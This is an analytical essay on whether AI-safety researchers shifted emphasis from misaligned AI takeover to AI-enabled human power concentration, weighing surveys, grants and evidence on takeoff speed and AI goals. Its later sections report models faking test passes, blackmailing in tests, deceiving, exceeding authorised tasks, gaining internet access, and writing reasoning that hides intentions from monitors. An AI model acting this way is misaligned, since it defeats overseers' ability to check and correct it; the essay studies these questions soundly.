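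She might have grounds to go part of the way. Obedient AI would suit a would-be dictator, so the evidence that lowered her estimate of takeover could reasonably raise the one in ten. If she raised it to 15 percent, power concentration would come to 12 points and her total to 32. To raise it as far as 32.5 percent, she would need new evidence about the people who might seize power, for example that a company was hiding loyalties in its models or that a government was removing the legal checks on who commands its military AI.

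### Four tests for a real case

The clearest case of moving the goalposts would be a single person who lowered their estimate of takeover risk without admitting it, kept their total risk estimate the same, and had no separate evidence for their new worry about power concentration. Real cases are likely to be messier.

If comparable estimates show that a person's total probability of catastrophe fell, that counts strongly against the charge. A steady total is more ambiguous, because new evidence may have arrived or the person may have reclassified a borderline case, such as an AI secretly loyal to a chief executive, from takeover to power concentration. Steady demands don't show that the total is steady. Someone who honestly lowers their estimate from 46 to 28 percent will keep asking for the same restrictions if they think either level of risk justifies them.

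*Did the person admit the change?* An admission is most useful when the person names the old claim and says what was wrong with it, as Christiano did. Someone who doesn't admit a change may only have forgotten their old view. Garfinkel was "a bit fuzzy" about views he had held just a few years earlier. Old publications can help, but they don't always show what their writers believed. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, has explained that people writing for machine-learning conferences often could not give their real reasons because reviewers would object. He had heard of one reviewer who called a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by the safety of human-level AI.

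*Is there independent evidence for the new claim?* One test is whether the case would persuade someone who had never worried about AI takeover. Garfinkel has observed that people concerned with existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. For some threats, he thought it was reasonable on first hearing to put the chance of an existentially bad outcome at about 10 percent. A community's total estimate of risk could therefore stay high without any dishonesty, if its members study one threat and become less afraid of it, then hear of another that nobody has studied and give that one 10 percent too. A figure chosen for lack of information is a reasonable starting point, but it can't make up for the loss of a better-supported claim.

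It is fairly easy to check whether the same person changed position when that person has a long public record. It is harder with an organisation, whose staff may change while it keeps its name and donors and goes on asking for money. If a group raised money by predicting AI takeover and now raises it by warning of dictatorship, its donors can fairly ask what became of the earlier prediction, even if everyone who made it has left.

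## Whether emphasis moved, and the reasons given

Emphasis has moved towards AI-enabled power concentration, mainly among effective altruists and the organisations close to them, and mostly since 2024. The shift is easy to exaggerate because very few people worked on the topic before then, and most AI-safety work is still about misaligned systems. Some insiders have tried to explain the shift, and one of their explanations amounts to admitting that the charge is partly true.

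### What researchers worried about in 2020

The best baseline is a survey from August 2020. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations and got 75 replies. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause.

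The first scenario was a sudden takeover by a single hostile system, which readers associate with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Two others came from an essay by Christiano. In one, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future. The remaining two were a war between humans that would not have become catastrophic without AI, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

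None of the five scenarios stood out, with median answers ranging from 10 to 12.5 percent, while "other scenarios" got 20 percent. Researchers disagreed widely, and each scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one of them. They had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent put 50 percent on the three misaligned AI scenarios combined. Because every answer assumed a catastrophe, the figures show how likely researchers thought each scenario was relative to the others, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

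The options did not include rule by a small group of humans. A researcher worried about this would have had to put it under misuse, which covered every other deliberate abuse of AI outside war, or under "other scenarios". Clarke and colleagues had picked the five scenarios most prominent in earlier discussions, so the omission is some evidence of what the field was discussing in 2020.

By then, 69 percent of the respondents had already lowered their probability for the first scenario, the sudden takeover by one system, since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that these researchers might have come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first. Either way, the timing fits the critics' charge poorly. Even if confidence in the sudden takeover was already falling in 2020, power concentration rose up the priority lists only about four years later. In between, the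 field discussed slower kinds of misaligned takeover, among other things.

### Lists and grants since 2024

The main events were these:

- July 2024: The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, began reviewing applications for up to $4 million in grants to counter AI-driven power concentration.
- January to April 2025: Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual disempowerment, and Forethought published one on AI-enabled coups.
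- April 2025: 80,000 Hours published a short article on AI-enabled power grabs, drawing largely on Forethought's paper.
- June 2025: 80,000 Hours put power grabs near the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems.
- December 2025: Hadshar updated the article, by now much longer and retitled *Extreme power concentration*.
- January 2026: A copy of the list in Small Wars Journal (2026) had power-seeking AI systems first and extreme power concentration second, ahead of engineered pandemics.
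- February 2026: Two polls at a summit on existential risk found strong support for more work on power concentration.
- May 2026: A longtermist asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why her colleagues had become so much less focused on human extinction.

80,000 Hours announced a change in emphasis in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). It said that it had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, but that its main article had "primarily concerned" AI with goals at odds with human interests. It still considered that danger very pressing, but explained that "as AI has advanced, more issues have come into view". It wasn't sure how likely or severe power grabs would be, but it said so few people worked on them that it might be even more important for people to consider working on them than on AI takeover. It added that power grabs might turn out to be less pressing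 once more people had looked into them.

The topic was not entirely new to the list either. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours replaced an older entry on "risks of stable totalitarianism", which it had filed under emerging challenges, with one on power grabs that covered similar ground. It narrowed the topic to the scenarios it found most urgent, renamed it and moved it up the list.

The Future of Life Institute presented power concentration alongside AI takeover, not as a substitute for it. Its call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, warns of governments that use AI for surveillance and of companies more powerful than elected governments. It then describes a scenario in which superintelligent systems take over, leaving no human in charge, and may cause human extinction. The 13 funded projects also vary. One pays journalists to trace AI companies' lobbying and campaign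 contributions, another forecasts which forms of lock-in are likely, and a third looks for safeguards that users cannot remove from openly released models. The journalism project fits the AI Now Institute's concern with today's dominant companies.

The sums involved are small. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme that is presumably this one, though she said more money was available privately. She also advised most people to keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly yet, since clumsy efforts could backfire. For instance, publicising how a small group could seize power might give someone the idea.

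A staff member at Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, went much further in a comment on *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's announcement of the article. The commenter wrote that the risk seemed "equal or greater to me than AI takeover risk", and that effective altruists and AI-safety researchers had historically focused more on misalignment, but was "not sure if that choice has held up". They hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on power concentration by 2027, and invited people with plans to apply for funding. This insider clearly doubted the old emphasis, but the comment doesn't show whether their own estimate of takeover risk had fallen. They could have reached the same view by coming to fear dictators more.

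### Two polls from one summit

In February 2026, leaders of organisations that work on existential risk met at the Summit on Existential Security, a small event. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* gives the answers of 59 attendees who agreed to share them. The organisers asked whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to various risks, on a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". AI-enabled takeover by humans got the strongest support, averaging +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

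That slight preference for less work on misaligned AI came almost entirely from attendees who expected the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to reach 50 percent only after 2032. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy. These attendees leaned substantially towards fewer resources for misaligned takeover, while those who gave 2032 or earlier leaned towards more. Across all attendees, the median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, although that figure combines several routes to catastrophe.

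One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a cluster of views, which he thought made up perhaps 30 percent of thinking about AI safety. The organisers had then recommended memos by prominent members of that cluster, several of which argued for more work on human takeover, and reported the attendees' agreement as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. Another commenter listed groups with a different outlook, including MIRI, the Pause AI campaign and academic machine-learning researchers. The critic seems right about whom the poll represents, but it is harder to know whether the memos changed many answers.

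The question was also ambiguous. Some attendees may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more work on everything, while others may have assumed that more money for one risk meant less for another. Those in the second group could have voted for less work on misaligned AI only because they wanted more work on dictators.

The second poll was much smaller. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought who helped found effective altruism, asked attendees to rank nine problems by where they would assign one highly capable person. He combined the rankings using Borda scores, which add up the points awarded for each place. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. How AI affects people's ability to reason and coordinate tied for third with how to govern a world that has AGI. Biological risks came fifth.

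Only 16 people answered. MacAskill called this a massive caveat and added that those who chose to respond were probably not typical. His own organisation had also done much to promote the winning topic, which may have affected who replied. The ranking does not show how close first and second place were, and it measured emphasis, not estimates.

MacAskill offered the result as some evidence that priorities had shifted. However, both polls show only where priorities stood in February 2026, because nobody had asked the same people the same questions before. The 2020 survey makes a shift more plausible, because it didn't list a category that organisers were treating as a leading one by 2026. But the 2020 and 2026 figures can't be compared directly to measure the size of any shift.

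### Who moved

The fullest discussion of the shift began on 19 May 2026, when Michelle Hutchinson (2026) posted *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hutchinson, a longtermist, wrote that a decade earlier people who cared about the very long-run future had mostly tried to prevent human extinction. Now they much more often worked on problems that they did not expect to cause extinction, such as extreme power concentration. This confused her because it seemed extremely hard to do anything today that would predictably affect the world in trillions of years, and preventing extinction seemed to be the clearest exception.

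When a commenter suggested that she was confusing longtermists with AI-safety researchers in general, Hutchinson said she meant people who had called themselves longtermists for years and had changed what they worked on. This supports the critics' fourth premise, that the people who moved are the ones who made the old predictions. She gave no names or numbers, though, and worrying about extinction is not quite the same as predicting an AI takeover.

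Others in the discussion described changes in who was being counted. One pointed out that AI safety had been a strange interest held mainly by longtermists and naturally became less longtermist as it went mainstream. Jordan Arel speculated that some people who cared most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists because the word had become a liability. The remaining longtermists would then look less interested in extinction even if nobody had changed their work. Tobias Häberli agreed that there had been a shift over the previous two years, but remembered the period just before it as unusually focused on extinction. He recalled more talk of positive visions for the future a decade ago. Hutchinson had not noticed that pattern.

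MacAskill thought that extinction was the wrong dividing line. He argued that humanity would probably survive even if AI disempowered it, because keeping some humans alive would take a superintelligence almost no resources, and only a few AI systems would need to care slightly about doing so. He put the chance that humanity would then survive beyond 2100 above 50 percent and perhaps at 80 percent. Other commenters doubted this. But if he is right, people who worried about AI takeover were often worrying about a world with survivors all along, and a fall in talk of extinction doesn't show that they stopped worrying about takeover. The evidence that Hutchinson's group shifted its worry from AI rulers to human ones is therefore weaker than her title suggests, although she did ask people about that specific change.

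### Three reasons from changes in the world

Hutchinson asked around for explanations and reported three developments that might justify giving power concentration a higher priority.

The first reason is that aligning AI looks more promising than some people expected. Ten years ago, she wrote, it seemed plausible that AI would not understand human goals at all. Current models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request. When they go wrong, their aims often make sense to humans, as when a model cheats to finish a task. She thought this made a future ruled by AI with utterly alien goals, which had been the leading candidate to cause human extinction, less likely.

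Hutchinson conceded the second and third premises of the charge, that one takeover prediction had weakened and that this helped to shift people's emphasis. She did so publicly and named both the old expectation and the evidence against it, which makes her a poor example of someone moving the goalposts. Critics could reply that she was speaking for people who had not explained themselves. She had found fairly little written about why longtermists should change their priorities, though one commenter responded with a list of earlier posts.

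It is hard to tell how much this reason influenced people. Hutchinson didn't say how many people had given it to her, and the summit's attendees were still arguing about how well alignment was going. MIRI's answer to Barnett, that understanding human values is not the same as caring about them, applies to her evidence too. Hutchinson also mentioned that many more people now work on alignment, so one extra person may add less than before, even if the problem is as hard as ever. This related reason doesn't depend on any prediction having failed.

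Her second reason is that AI progress has been continuous and fairly quick. If AI went from useless to superintelligent within days, humans would have little chance to take control of it for their own ends. If progress took many decades, governments and courts could adapt. At a pace between these, an ambitious group has time to notice that controlling superintelligence would be useful and to make plans, but institutions may not have time to stop the group.

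Hutchinson's reason gives some positive support for the worry about power concentration, which the failure of the sudden-jump scenario alone would not. It explains why "fairly quick" progress would suit a human conspirator. A critic may find it suspicious that pessimists first feared a sudden jump and then, when progress turned out to be gradual, found a danger in that too. But the argument does not treat every speed as equally bad, because it implies that slow enough progress would be reassuring. Its weakness is that nobody knows where "fairly quick" ends. A period long enough for a company to plan a coup may also be long enough for employees, rivals or a legislature to find out.

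The third reason is American politics. Hutchinson wrote that the federal government seemed unusually opposed to safety-focused AI laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than people might have expected at this stage of AI development. Weak regulation could let company executives gather unusual power, and weak checks on a president could let him do the same. She found it less convincing that AI executives had also proved hungrier for power than expected.

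This reason supports the critics' charge the least of the three. It concerns the humans who might seize power, and it would justify alarm even if AI takeover looked as likely as before. It can't explain the whole shift, because the Future of Life Institute was already reviewing grant applications months before the November 2024 presidential election, but it could explain why interest grew so quickly in 2025.

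The new worry, like the old one, would weaken if AI failed to become much more capable. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that she would not be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI stayed at its current level forever. Her fear depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work, so that a small group no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. The new worry would, however, survive the discovery that alignment is easy, which is how the critics think the old worry could fail.

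### Three causes that may not justify the change

Hutchinson then listed developments that might have changed people's minds without giving them good grounds to do so.

One reason given was the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI and its rival DeepMind had originally talked a great deal about keeping the world safe. Hutchinson thought events like the change of board made people viscerally aware of how much some leading figures wanted power, even if people should have expected it in theory. Such events can draw attention to a risk without making it more likely.

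She may be too strict here. The board was supposed to be able to overrule the company's leaders for the sake of its mission, but when it tried to remove one, he returned and most of the board members left. Anyone who had counted on that arrangement to restrain an executive had a reason to raise their estimate of the risk of power concentration. Either way, the episode was not evidence about whether AI systems would pursue goals of their own, so it is an alternative to the critics' preferred explanation.

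Another cause was political division, which made protecting democracy feel more urgent. This overlaps with her point about the federal government, and the same news could easily produce both a justified estimate and an exaggerated feeling. People who turned to power concentration because politics frightened them may have overreacted, but they were not covering up a failed prediction about AI, so this cause doesn't support the charge either.

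The last cause, and the one critics are most likely to suspect, is public appeal. As AI became a mainstream subject, a larger coalition formed around making it safe, and many of its members had no special interest in the far future. Hutchinson observed that many people find extreme power concentration more plausible than extinction, which gives longtermists a "perhaps unconscious" incentive to stress it. A commenter went further and said public appeal could explain the entire shift.

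There is some direct evidence for this incentive. One respondent to the larger summit poll wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover because it was an important threat and "potentially more legible to politicians and the public". Experts outside the longtermist world also take a similar risk seriously. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* drew on 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and AI safety institutes, who placed "power centralization" among the five AI risks with the most severe expected harms by 2030. That category is broader than dictatorship and includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, but a campaigner looking for allies would still find far more of them on this subject.

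If people changed their emphasis because power concentration persuades more listeners, the third premise is false, even if that motive is unflattering. This incentive would support the premise only if takeover had become less persuasive because the evidence for it had weakened, and nobody in the discussion showed that this had happened.

80,000 Hours has also not behaved much like an organisation choosing its message for popularity. Hadshar called power concentration a "spicy topic", suggested less adversarial language than "power grabs", and worried about making the risk more salient to people who seek power. 80,000 Hours also advised most readers not to work on the issue directly, which would be odd if it were promoting the issue for its wide appeal. Other organisations may have been less restrained, and even people who are careful about publicity could be influenced by an issue's appeal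 without realising it.

Hutchinson became somewhat more inclined to prioritise dangers other than extinction, but still doubted that human power concentration was comparable to AI takeover. Her main worry about her own reasons was that she was deferring to the "general zeitgeist" without fully understanding the reasoning behind it. If many people deferred in this way, the shift would be weak evidence that power concentration is dangerous, because most of them would not have assessed the danger themselves. It would also be weak evidence of goalpost-moving, because people who had never reassessed takeover would have no failed prediction to hide.

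### The reply that the move corrects earlier neglect

MacAskill gave a different explanation in his reply to Hutchinson. He estimated that effective altruists and the AI-safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into AI-enabled power concentration. He wrote that this ratio was "out of whack" and that part of the shift in emphasis was a correction.

His figure was an informal guess, adjusted for the quality of the work, but the available headcounts are roughly consistent with it. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. Hadshar's "few dozen people" on power concentration would make the ratio roughly 20 or 40 to one. The two groups' work overlaps, since audits that search a model for hidden goals can catch both a misaligned AI and one secretly loyal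 to an executive.

A simple calculation shows why neglect matters so much in this reasoning. Suppose each doubling of the workforce on a problem does an amount of good proportional to the problem's importance. The first few people then achieve far more than the last few, and the value of one extra person is proportional to the problem's importance divided by the number of people already working on it. With 1,000 people on alignment and 40 on power concentration, an extra person does more good on power concentration unless alignment is more than 25 times as important. If alignment is five times as important, the extra person does five times as much good on power concentration.

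On the same assumptions, the advantage disappears once 200 people work on power concentration, because the number of people working on each problem is then proportional to its importance. Neglect can therefore justify rapid growth in a tiny field, but not moving most of the 1,000. These assumptions may not hold in practice, since the first people to enter a field sometimes achieve little because nobody knows what would help. The funder from Coefficient Giving expected the first 50 to have a rough time.

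The argument fits the record fairly well. 80,000 Hours gave neglect as a reason when it changed its list in June 2025, and one respondent to the larger summit poll said that all the risks deserved more support and that they had answered mainly by which seemed most neglected. The argument also explains why 80,000 Hours raised power concentration to second place but left power-seeking AI in first, which would be strange if people had replaced one claim with another.

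Neglect alone cannot explain the timing, because hardly anyone was studying AI-enabled coups in 2016 either, and longtermists did not rush to start. The growth of alignment research is part of the explanation, since the two fields were presumably closer in size when alignment had few researchers. American politics and faster AI progress may also have contributed. But defenders who say the community is now correcting a mistake have to accept that for years, people who claimed to be looking for the most important neglected problems spent very little time on this one.

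## Whether takeover predictions had grown weaker

The prediction of a misaligned AI takeover combines several claims, and some have held up much better than others. In the version best known from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, AI improves suddenly, one developer's system gets far ahead of every other, its goals are alien to human ones, it deceives its makers, and it seizes control. The seizure of control is the catastrophe, and the other claims are mostly reasons to expect it. The prediction doesn't require all of them. Christiano's scenarios, for example, involve many systems that improve gradually, so evidence against a sudden jump does little to weaken his version.

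Two texts from 2025 contain the fullest case that the takeover prediction has failed. In August David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, argued that steady progress and close competition between companies had proved the pessimists wrong. In November Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu attacked the claim that AI would have alien goals and complained that its defenders would accept no observation as evidence against it. Events in 2026 have supported some of these criticisms and made others outdated.

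### A sudden takeoff

In a post that Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints in full, Sacks said the pessimists had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly reaches godlike intelligence. Instead, he saw several models with similar scores. Companies kept overtaking one another with each release, which he thought should be impossible after a rapid take-off, and their models were developing separate strengths in areas such as coding and mathematics. He didn't deny that AI was improving quickly. Tyler Cowen, the economist who reprinted the post, was pleased with OpenAI's new GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive.

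Sacks was right that no rapid takeoff had happened. But in the usual accounts, a takeoff begins when AI can do most of the work of AI research, and in August 2025 it couldn't. Until AI can do that, people who expect a takeoff and people who don't should both expect ordinary competition between companies, so the competition Sacks described is weak evidence for either side.

Language models have for years been better than most people at some tasks and unreliable at others. That record counts more heavily against an older expectation, that AI would go from obviously inferior to vastly superhuman with almost nothing in between. Researchers had changed their minds well before Sacks wrote. In a 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, most respondents had lowered the probability they gave to a sudden takeover by a single system.

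Other critics doubted that language models would soon become capable enough to be dangerous. In the summer of 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, drafted a list of their failings, which included breaking the rules of chess and miscounting letters. He wrote that expecting solutions to all of them within two or three years "beggars belief". *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, which Marcus published in 2026, includes the list and quotes with approval the writer Casey Mock, who had called the pessimists' forecasts wrong "nearly without exception". AI has since improved so fast that much of the list is out of date. Mock's complaint was largely about politics. He thought the pessimists had imagined officials who respond sensibly to careful arguments, and had not considered what the present US government would do with powerful AI. He may be right, but this has little bearing on whether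 AI systems will seek power.

It has been hard to tell whether AI progress is speeding up. One common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that time horizons had been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. For recent models, they doubled every three and a half months, or grew about tenfold a year. The post adds that the faster growth could be an artefact of the tasks chosen for the test.

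Revenue is even harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the combined rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

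The most direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, on which Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

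The estimate is less firm than "twice as fast" suggests. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it.

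Even at double its old speed, AI progress would be far slower than a takeoff that lasts days. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, ten years of ordinary progress will take five, which leaves time for laws and elections. If the pace instead doubles every year, from two to four to eight times the old rate, the next three years will bring 14 years' worth of ordinary progress, and the two after that another 48. METR's data cover roughly one year of acceleration, which is too little to tell which path AI is on, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing for another year.

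A fast takeoff depends on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. In 2025 Sacks could reasonably treat that as speculation, but by late 2026 it was probably happening. A takeoff over a few years has become easier to believe, though a sudden jump remains as doubtful as it was in 2020.

### One developer far ahead

Sacks's claims about competition have held up better. He counted five major American companies competing at the frontier. He expected open models, which anyone can download and modify, to offer 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He also quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of humans and AI rather than one dominant system that "will turn us all into paperclips".

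The leading companies are still close in AI capabilities. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's capabilities index. The prediction that one project would be far ahead of the others by the time AI became this capable looks weaker than it did when Bostrom published his book in 2014, and nothing since Sacks's post has revived it.

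He cautioned that this could change. The market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ends, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* added that an early leader in technology can lose to a company that doesn't exist yet, as the first search engines lost to Google. Public rankings also omit the models companies keep for internal use. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

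A small lead could also become more valuable. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rivals. If AI made all research ten times as fast and the company kept its three-month lead, its models would be ahead by two and a half years of progress at the old pace. That gap might be decisive in a conflict, although rivals could narrow it by copying ideas or stealing the model.

Close competition between AI systems rules out one route to takeover, the one in Bostrom's version, where the leading system wins because no rival is strong enough to stop it. But rival systems would protect people only if some of them reliably sided with humans, and systems that companies train by similar methods may have similar faults. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such systems to captive dragons that, once grown, will exchange a look and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can learn how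 AI behaves by imagining how dragons behave. They are right about the analogy, but Sacks's evidence that several systems are competing doesn't show that those systems would oppose one another.

### Alien goals

The claim about goals has weakened more than any other. Salib and Goldstein (2025) explain the classic argument in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*. According to that argument, a highly intelligent AI could want almost anything, so its goals were in effect a random draw from all possible goals, few of which allow for human survival. Even a harmless goal could go wrong. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely sure it has counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into equipment for counting them.

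Language models don't fit this picture well. They learn first by imitating human writing, and Salib and Goldstein argue that this gives the models roughly human goals. The two find it hard to imagine a current chatbot consuming the world to recount its paperclips. Salib has also argued that an AI would hesitate to build a more powerful successor because it could not be sure that the successor would share its goals. If he is right, the argument for runaway self-improvement is weaker.

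Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that training gives developers considerable control over a model's motives. They are answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who compare training to evolution and expect it to produce motives as hard to predict as the human taste for ice cream. They say evolution can shape an animal only through its genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts every connection in a network directly. They consider this much closer to how a person learns, as when a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest predictably comes to condemn it too.

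The comparison with evolution does look weak after this, but a developer with precise control over a network can still reward the wrong thing. When a company trains a model to write code, it typically rewards programs that pass a set of tests, so a model that fakes a pass earns the same reward as one that solves the problem. The child in the example might likewise learn to condemn moneylenders in public and lend at interest in private, and parents who saw only the public behaviour would praise that child as they would a sincere one.

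Yudkowsky and Soares listed worrying behaviour by real models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks, antisemitic outbursts and extreme flattery. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is recognisably human. A model that imitates Hitler is imitating a person, so in their view the list supports a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. They add that such behaviour is rare.

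This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems will want something incomprehensible, but it is less reassuring about takeover. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a single human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, probably because of ordinary selfishness. Salib and Goldstein similarly note that groups of humans fight wars over scarce resources. Human-like motives make it less likely that an AI would kill everyone as a side effect of some bizarre project, but an AI with such motives could still want power, as many people do.

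The argument from imitation may also be weakening. Reasoning models begin as imitators, but developers then train them to reach correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Salib and Goldstein compare this training to that of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes could not understand. They warned in May 2025 that such training might make models' goals less human again. The classic argument lost much of its support around 2023, when GPT-4 showed that a model could usually work out what people meant, but newer training methods have since made it somewhat harder to dismiss.

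### Deception and exceeding authority

The evidence that AI systems will deceive people or go beyond what people have authorised has become stronger. Sacks wrote in 2025 that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed constant prompting and checking. But a model can exceed its authority without inventing an objective, by pursuing the task it was given in ways that nobody allowed.

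In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had paused some of its training for two weeks after a security incident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

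Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that advanced models had accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic maintains that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause.

The main reason for caution about these reports is that the word "misalignment" is vague. It covers both a model that takes a shortcut to finish its task and one with a secret long-term plan, and the public accounts mostly describe behaviour closer to the shortcut. The companies could also be exaggerating, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one, but this is a weaker reason because the cancelled release and the new safeguards cost them money. eWeek reported that monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing needed during development.

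These episodes also support one part of Barnett and colleagues' argument, that companies can find faults in each version of an AI and correct them before the next. OpenAI's tests caught the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company released a later model in November. It had also introduced automatic monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the system has to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff have to pause the training or test if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

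But these methods find only what a model reveals. Part of the monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning. Fortune noted that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that such reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. People outside OpenAI cannot easily tell how well that has worked.

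Adamczewski observed in 2019 that without a sudden jump, weaker AI systems would presumably try to deceive people and get caught. The record of 2026 looks much like that. This is what someone should expect if misalignment is a real problem and progress is gradual, though it fits badly with the old story of an AI that behaves perfectly until it strikes.

### Takeover itself

No AI has seized control of anything like a country, and few pessimists expected the systems of 2025 or 2026 to do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The lack of a takeover so far is therefore weak evidence about whether one will happen.

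Barnett and colleagues note that millions of people use AI every day, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its goals were. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office is trying to poison everyone. It's possible, but they think nobody should believe it without specific evidence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models that would be so easy to make friendly, then claimed that their theory had allowed for them all along. They call a theory untestable if it explains every observation afterwards and predicts none beforehand, and consider it closer to theology than to science.

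How far this objection reaches depends on how likely a dangerous model would be to reveal itself. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 30 percent chance that a popular model has dangerous hidden goals, and the model then behaves well for a year. If they think a dangerous model would have had a 90 percent chance of revealing its goals in that time, their estimate should fall to about 4 percent. If they think it would have had a 90 percent chance of hiding them, their estimate should fall only to about 28 percent. Good behaviour is therefore strong evidence against the belief that misaligned AI would be easy to spot, but it hardly affects the belief that misaligned AI would hide. Barnett and colleagues are right that this kind of test cannot count against a belief in perfect concealment.

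One commenter defended that position, arguing that there are good reasons to expect some dangers to appear only in very capable systems. The same commenter complained that when researchers produce an example early, critics dismiss it as artificial. Both complaints can be fair. An argument about future systems can be sound without present examples, but its defenders should then be able to name something that would make them less worried. This is easier for pessimists who expect gradual progress. If companies had spent 2026 testing far more capable models and found less and less deception, those pessimists should have lowered their estimates. OpenAI's tests did not show such a decline.

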